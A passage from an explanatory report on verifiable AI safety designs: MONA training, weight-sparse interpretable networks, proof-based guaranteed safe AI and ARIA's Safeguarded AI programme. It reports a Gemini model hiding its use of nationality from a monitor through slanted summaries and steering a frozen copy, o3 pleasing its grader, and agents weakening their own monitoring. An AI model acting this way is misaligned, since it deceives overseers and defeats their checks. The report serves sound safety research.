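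The loan experiment shows most clearly why a monitor may not be enough. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, had to leave nationality out of its summary and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

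The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model made far worse decisions, while the MONA model did as well as before. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, it did not learn to hide nationality from the penalty.

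These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but the tasks were built to reward cheating. Both language model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had to tell the programming model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve. The results don't show how much cheating MONA would prevent in an agent that works for days on varied tasks.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof concerns what MONA training encourages, so a model may still carry out a multi-step plan that it learned elsewhere, such as from its pre-training text. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A model that had learned to please its grader, as OpenAI's o3 did, could keep doing so under MONA.

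The protection can also disappear if the overseer's approval depends on results. In one variation of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and approval depended on the quality of the copy's decision. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality in its decisions. An assessor reading the training code therefore has to check both where the approval comes from and how far ahead the rewards reach.

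MONA's protection also depends on how much work counts as one step. In the programming task, a model could cheat in a single step by writing a program that stores the expected answers, and MONA does not prevent that. If a developer counts a whole day of an agent's work as one step, most cheating could happen within a single step.

The main objection to MONA is that it may prevent a model from learning excellent plans that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder but later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In the grid task, MONA worked well when the approval was accurate. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, and looking too far ahead brought back the cheating.

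Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of performance, but they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect most cheating and that the harm was limited. That judgement looks weaker now that OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. But a company that gives up performance while its competitors don't may lose customers, so MONA is most likely to appeal where a hidden failure would be very harmful.

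### Building networks that people can read

If people could read a network as engineers read a circuit diagram, an assessor could look for bad plans directly. This is difficult in an ordinary network because each unit has many connections and takes part in many unrelated calculations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained to have far fewer connections. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

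The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. When they instead removed only the circuit, the model did much worse, which confirmed that it relied on the circuit.

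The researchers then explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Anyone who understands this can predict that the model can write too few closing brackets when a list is long. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In a list of 20 tokens, the same two opening brackets give an average of 0.1, so the model writes only one.

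The model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. It also closed too many brackets when the researchers put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list, as the circuit implied it would. These results are the most useful for an assessor because the researchers worked out from the design which inputs would make the model fail.

Explaining how a model does one task does not rule out other behavior. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217. They also found that some parts respond to several unrelated things. Engineers could trust Sizewell B's simple backup because they could examine everything it might do that affected safety,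 but nobody has examined a whole language model this way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead of whole tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Counting the zeros as explained makes the fraction of all weights large, but this overstates the result, because 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero and need no explanation. A dangerous behaviour would depend on the nonzero weights, so an assessor needs to know how many of those remain unexplained.

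A more immediate obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model cost $10 million to train, a sparse one could cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of what the largest models have. They conclude that their method cannot produce a readable frontier model.

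Researchers have suggested using a sparse model to help explain an ordinary one. In an early experiment, they trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

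Gao and colleagues hope that a bridged model covering one important behaviour, such as deception, could support a safety case. Two examples in a four-layer model are weak evidence that this would work. The assessor would also have to show that the sparse model copies every relevant part of the ordinary one, since a deceptive calculation could be in a part it missed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

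### Putting a proof between the AI and the world

An assessor would not need to understand a model if a reliable checker reviewed each of its actions first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring a mathematical guarantee that the AI, or what it produces, is safe. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the AI meets the specification.

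For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, other road users and the weather. The specification would be a set of ranked driving rules. Monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a simpler specification would take over when they don't.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

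| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully checked |
| Specification | Plain-language rules that another AI interprets | Formal rules that people have checked part by part |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure |

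Of the three components, the verifier now looks the most achievable. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, so people can examine it closely. Finding proofs is harder, but in 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do it. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries suggest that this hope was realistic, at least for software.

### Can anyone write the world model and the specification?

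*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) predates the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, but it gives a reason engineers might doubt that proposal. Systems such as self-driving cars work in what the paper calls an open context, where nobody can specify the right behaviour for every possible situation. Some situations are unknown when engineers design the system, and others appear later as the world changes.

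The proposal's own mathematics shows how accurate the world model has to be. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that it proves safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at one in 10,000, this guarantees about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. To guarantee 99.9% over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in ten million. By the 3/p rule, testing the world model to that standard would take about 30 million independent observations without an error. With the proof, the world model has to be tested instead of the AI. This is still an improvement if many AI systems can share one model, or if the model covers something stable, such as how a brake works.

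A world model can be made more reliable by having it predict less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier could check that the system is safe in every case. This could make the system useless. Suppose a pedestrian two metres from a car's path could start running towards it at five metres per second. They would reach it in 0.4 seconds. A car braking at five metres per second squared slows by only two metres per second in that time, so to be certain of stopping, it could not pass the pedestrian at more than about 7 kilometres per hour.

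Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an AI with a harmful goal needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's world model has to be right about every plan it approves. Their better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so an assessor can challenge them.

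Harm is harder to specify than a collision, because nobody has a complete definition of harm. A simpler rule may allow harm that engineers did not foresee. For example, a household robot that must never grip a person firmly could follow that rule and refuse to lift someone who had fallen. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such simplified rules can fail when an AI system has a strong incentive to get around them.

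They note that a specification has an advantage over an ordinary reward: a system can satisfy it completely and then has nothing to gain by optimising further. They also propose starting with tasks whose rules are easier to write, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This seems the most promising route. However, a set of narrow guarantees would not guarantee the safety of a general-purpose assistant, which can do harm in ways that none of them covers.

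### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, set out to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as the first programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted it to provide the kind of safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

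ARIA has since stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial progress would soon provide much of what the team would have built. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

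*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, gives another reason for the change. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA adds that events have disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and decided to focus on cybersecurity first.

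Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military research programme offers some precedent. Its verified software, which included the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter carrying a crew. The British programme will run until the end of 2027.

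ARIA's change of course did not result from a finding by its researchers that world models are impossible. But the new focus makes the problem easier, since a firewall deals mainly with network traffic, which engineers can describe precisely. Success would show that AI can make verified software much cheaper, but it would provide little evidence that anyone can write a world model for an AI that advises people or runs a business.

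### What an assessor could check

An assessor does not have to trust a model's account of itself under any of these proposals. The proposals differ in which failures they exclude and in what the assessor must trust instead.

| Design | Failures it excludes or makes rarer | What to check | Evidence so far | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Misuse of knowledge the model never learned | The filter and the remaining data | Models with 6.9 billion parameters | Someone supplies the missing text |
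| MONA | Multi-step cheating that training would reward | The training code and the source of approval | Three simple environments | A hack that fits in one step |
| Weight-sparse networks | Faults that people can find by reading | The weights | Three circuits explained by hand | A harmful calculation in an unexplained part |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any breach of the specification | The world model, specification and proof | Verified software, but no general-purpose AI | A wrong world model or specification |

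With filtering and MONA, the assessor has to trust the developer's records. Clean data and correct training code are irrelevant if the released model came from a different training run, and repeating the run to check could cost as much as the original. The records are also often missing. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

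A readable network would be easier to assess because the evidence is in the weights, so an assessor who has them can repeat the experiments without knowing how the developer trained the model. But explaining a large model would probably require other AI systems, and the assessor would need to check their explanations by changing parts of the network and seeing whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

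A proof requires the least trust in the model. Even an AI that is trying to cause harm cannot get an invalid proof past a sound checker. This protection works only if the AI cannot act without the checker's approval. It also weakens if the AI helps write the specification or the world model, which is likely for any complicated task.

Because the designs address different failures, a developer could combine them. Suppose a filtered model has a 5% chance of being able to explain how to make a certain pathogen, and a verified DNA synthesiser has a 5% chance of producing it if requested. If these chances are independent, the chance that both defences fail is 0.25%. But the filter and the synthesiser both need a list of dangerous pathogens. If there is a 1% chance that both lists omit this pathogen, causing both defences to fail, the total rises to about 1.25%, five times as high. Having separate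 teams compile the lists might not prevent this, because some of Knight and Leveson's programmers overlooked the same cases even though they worked separately.
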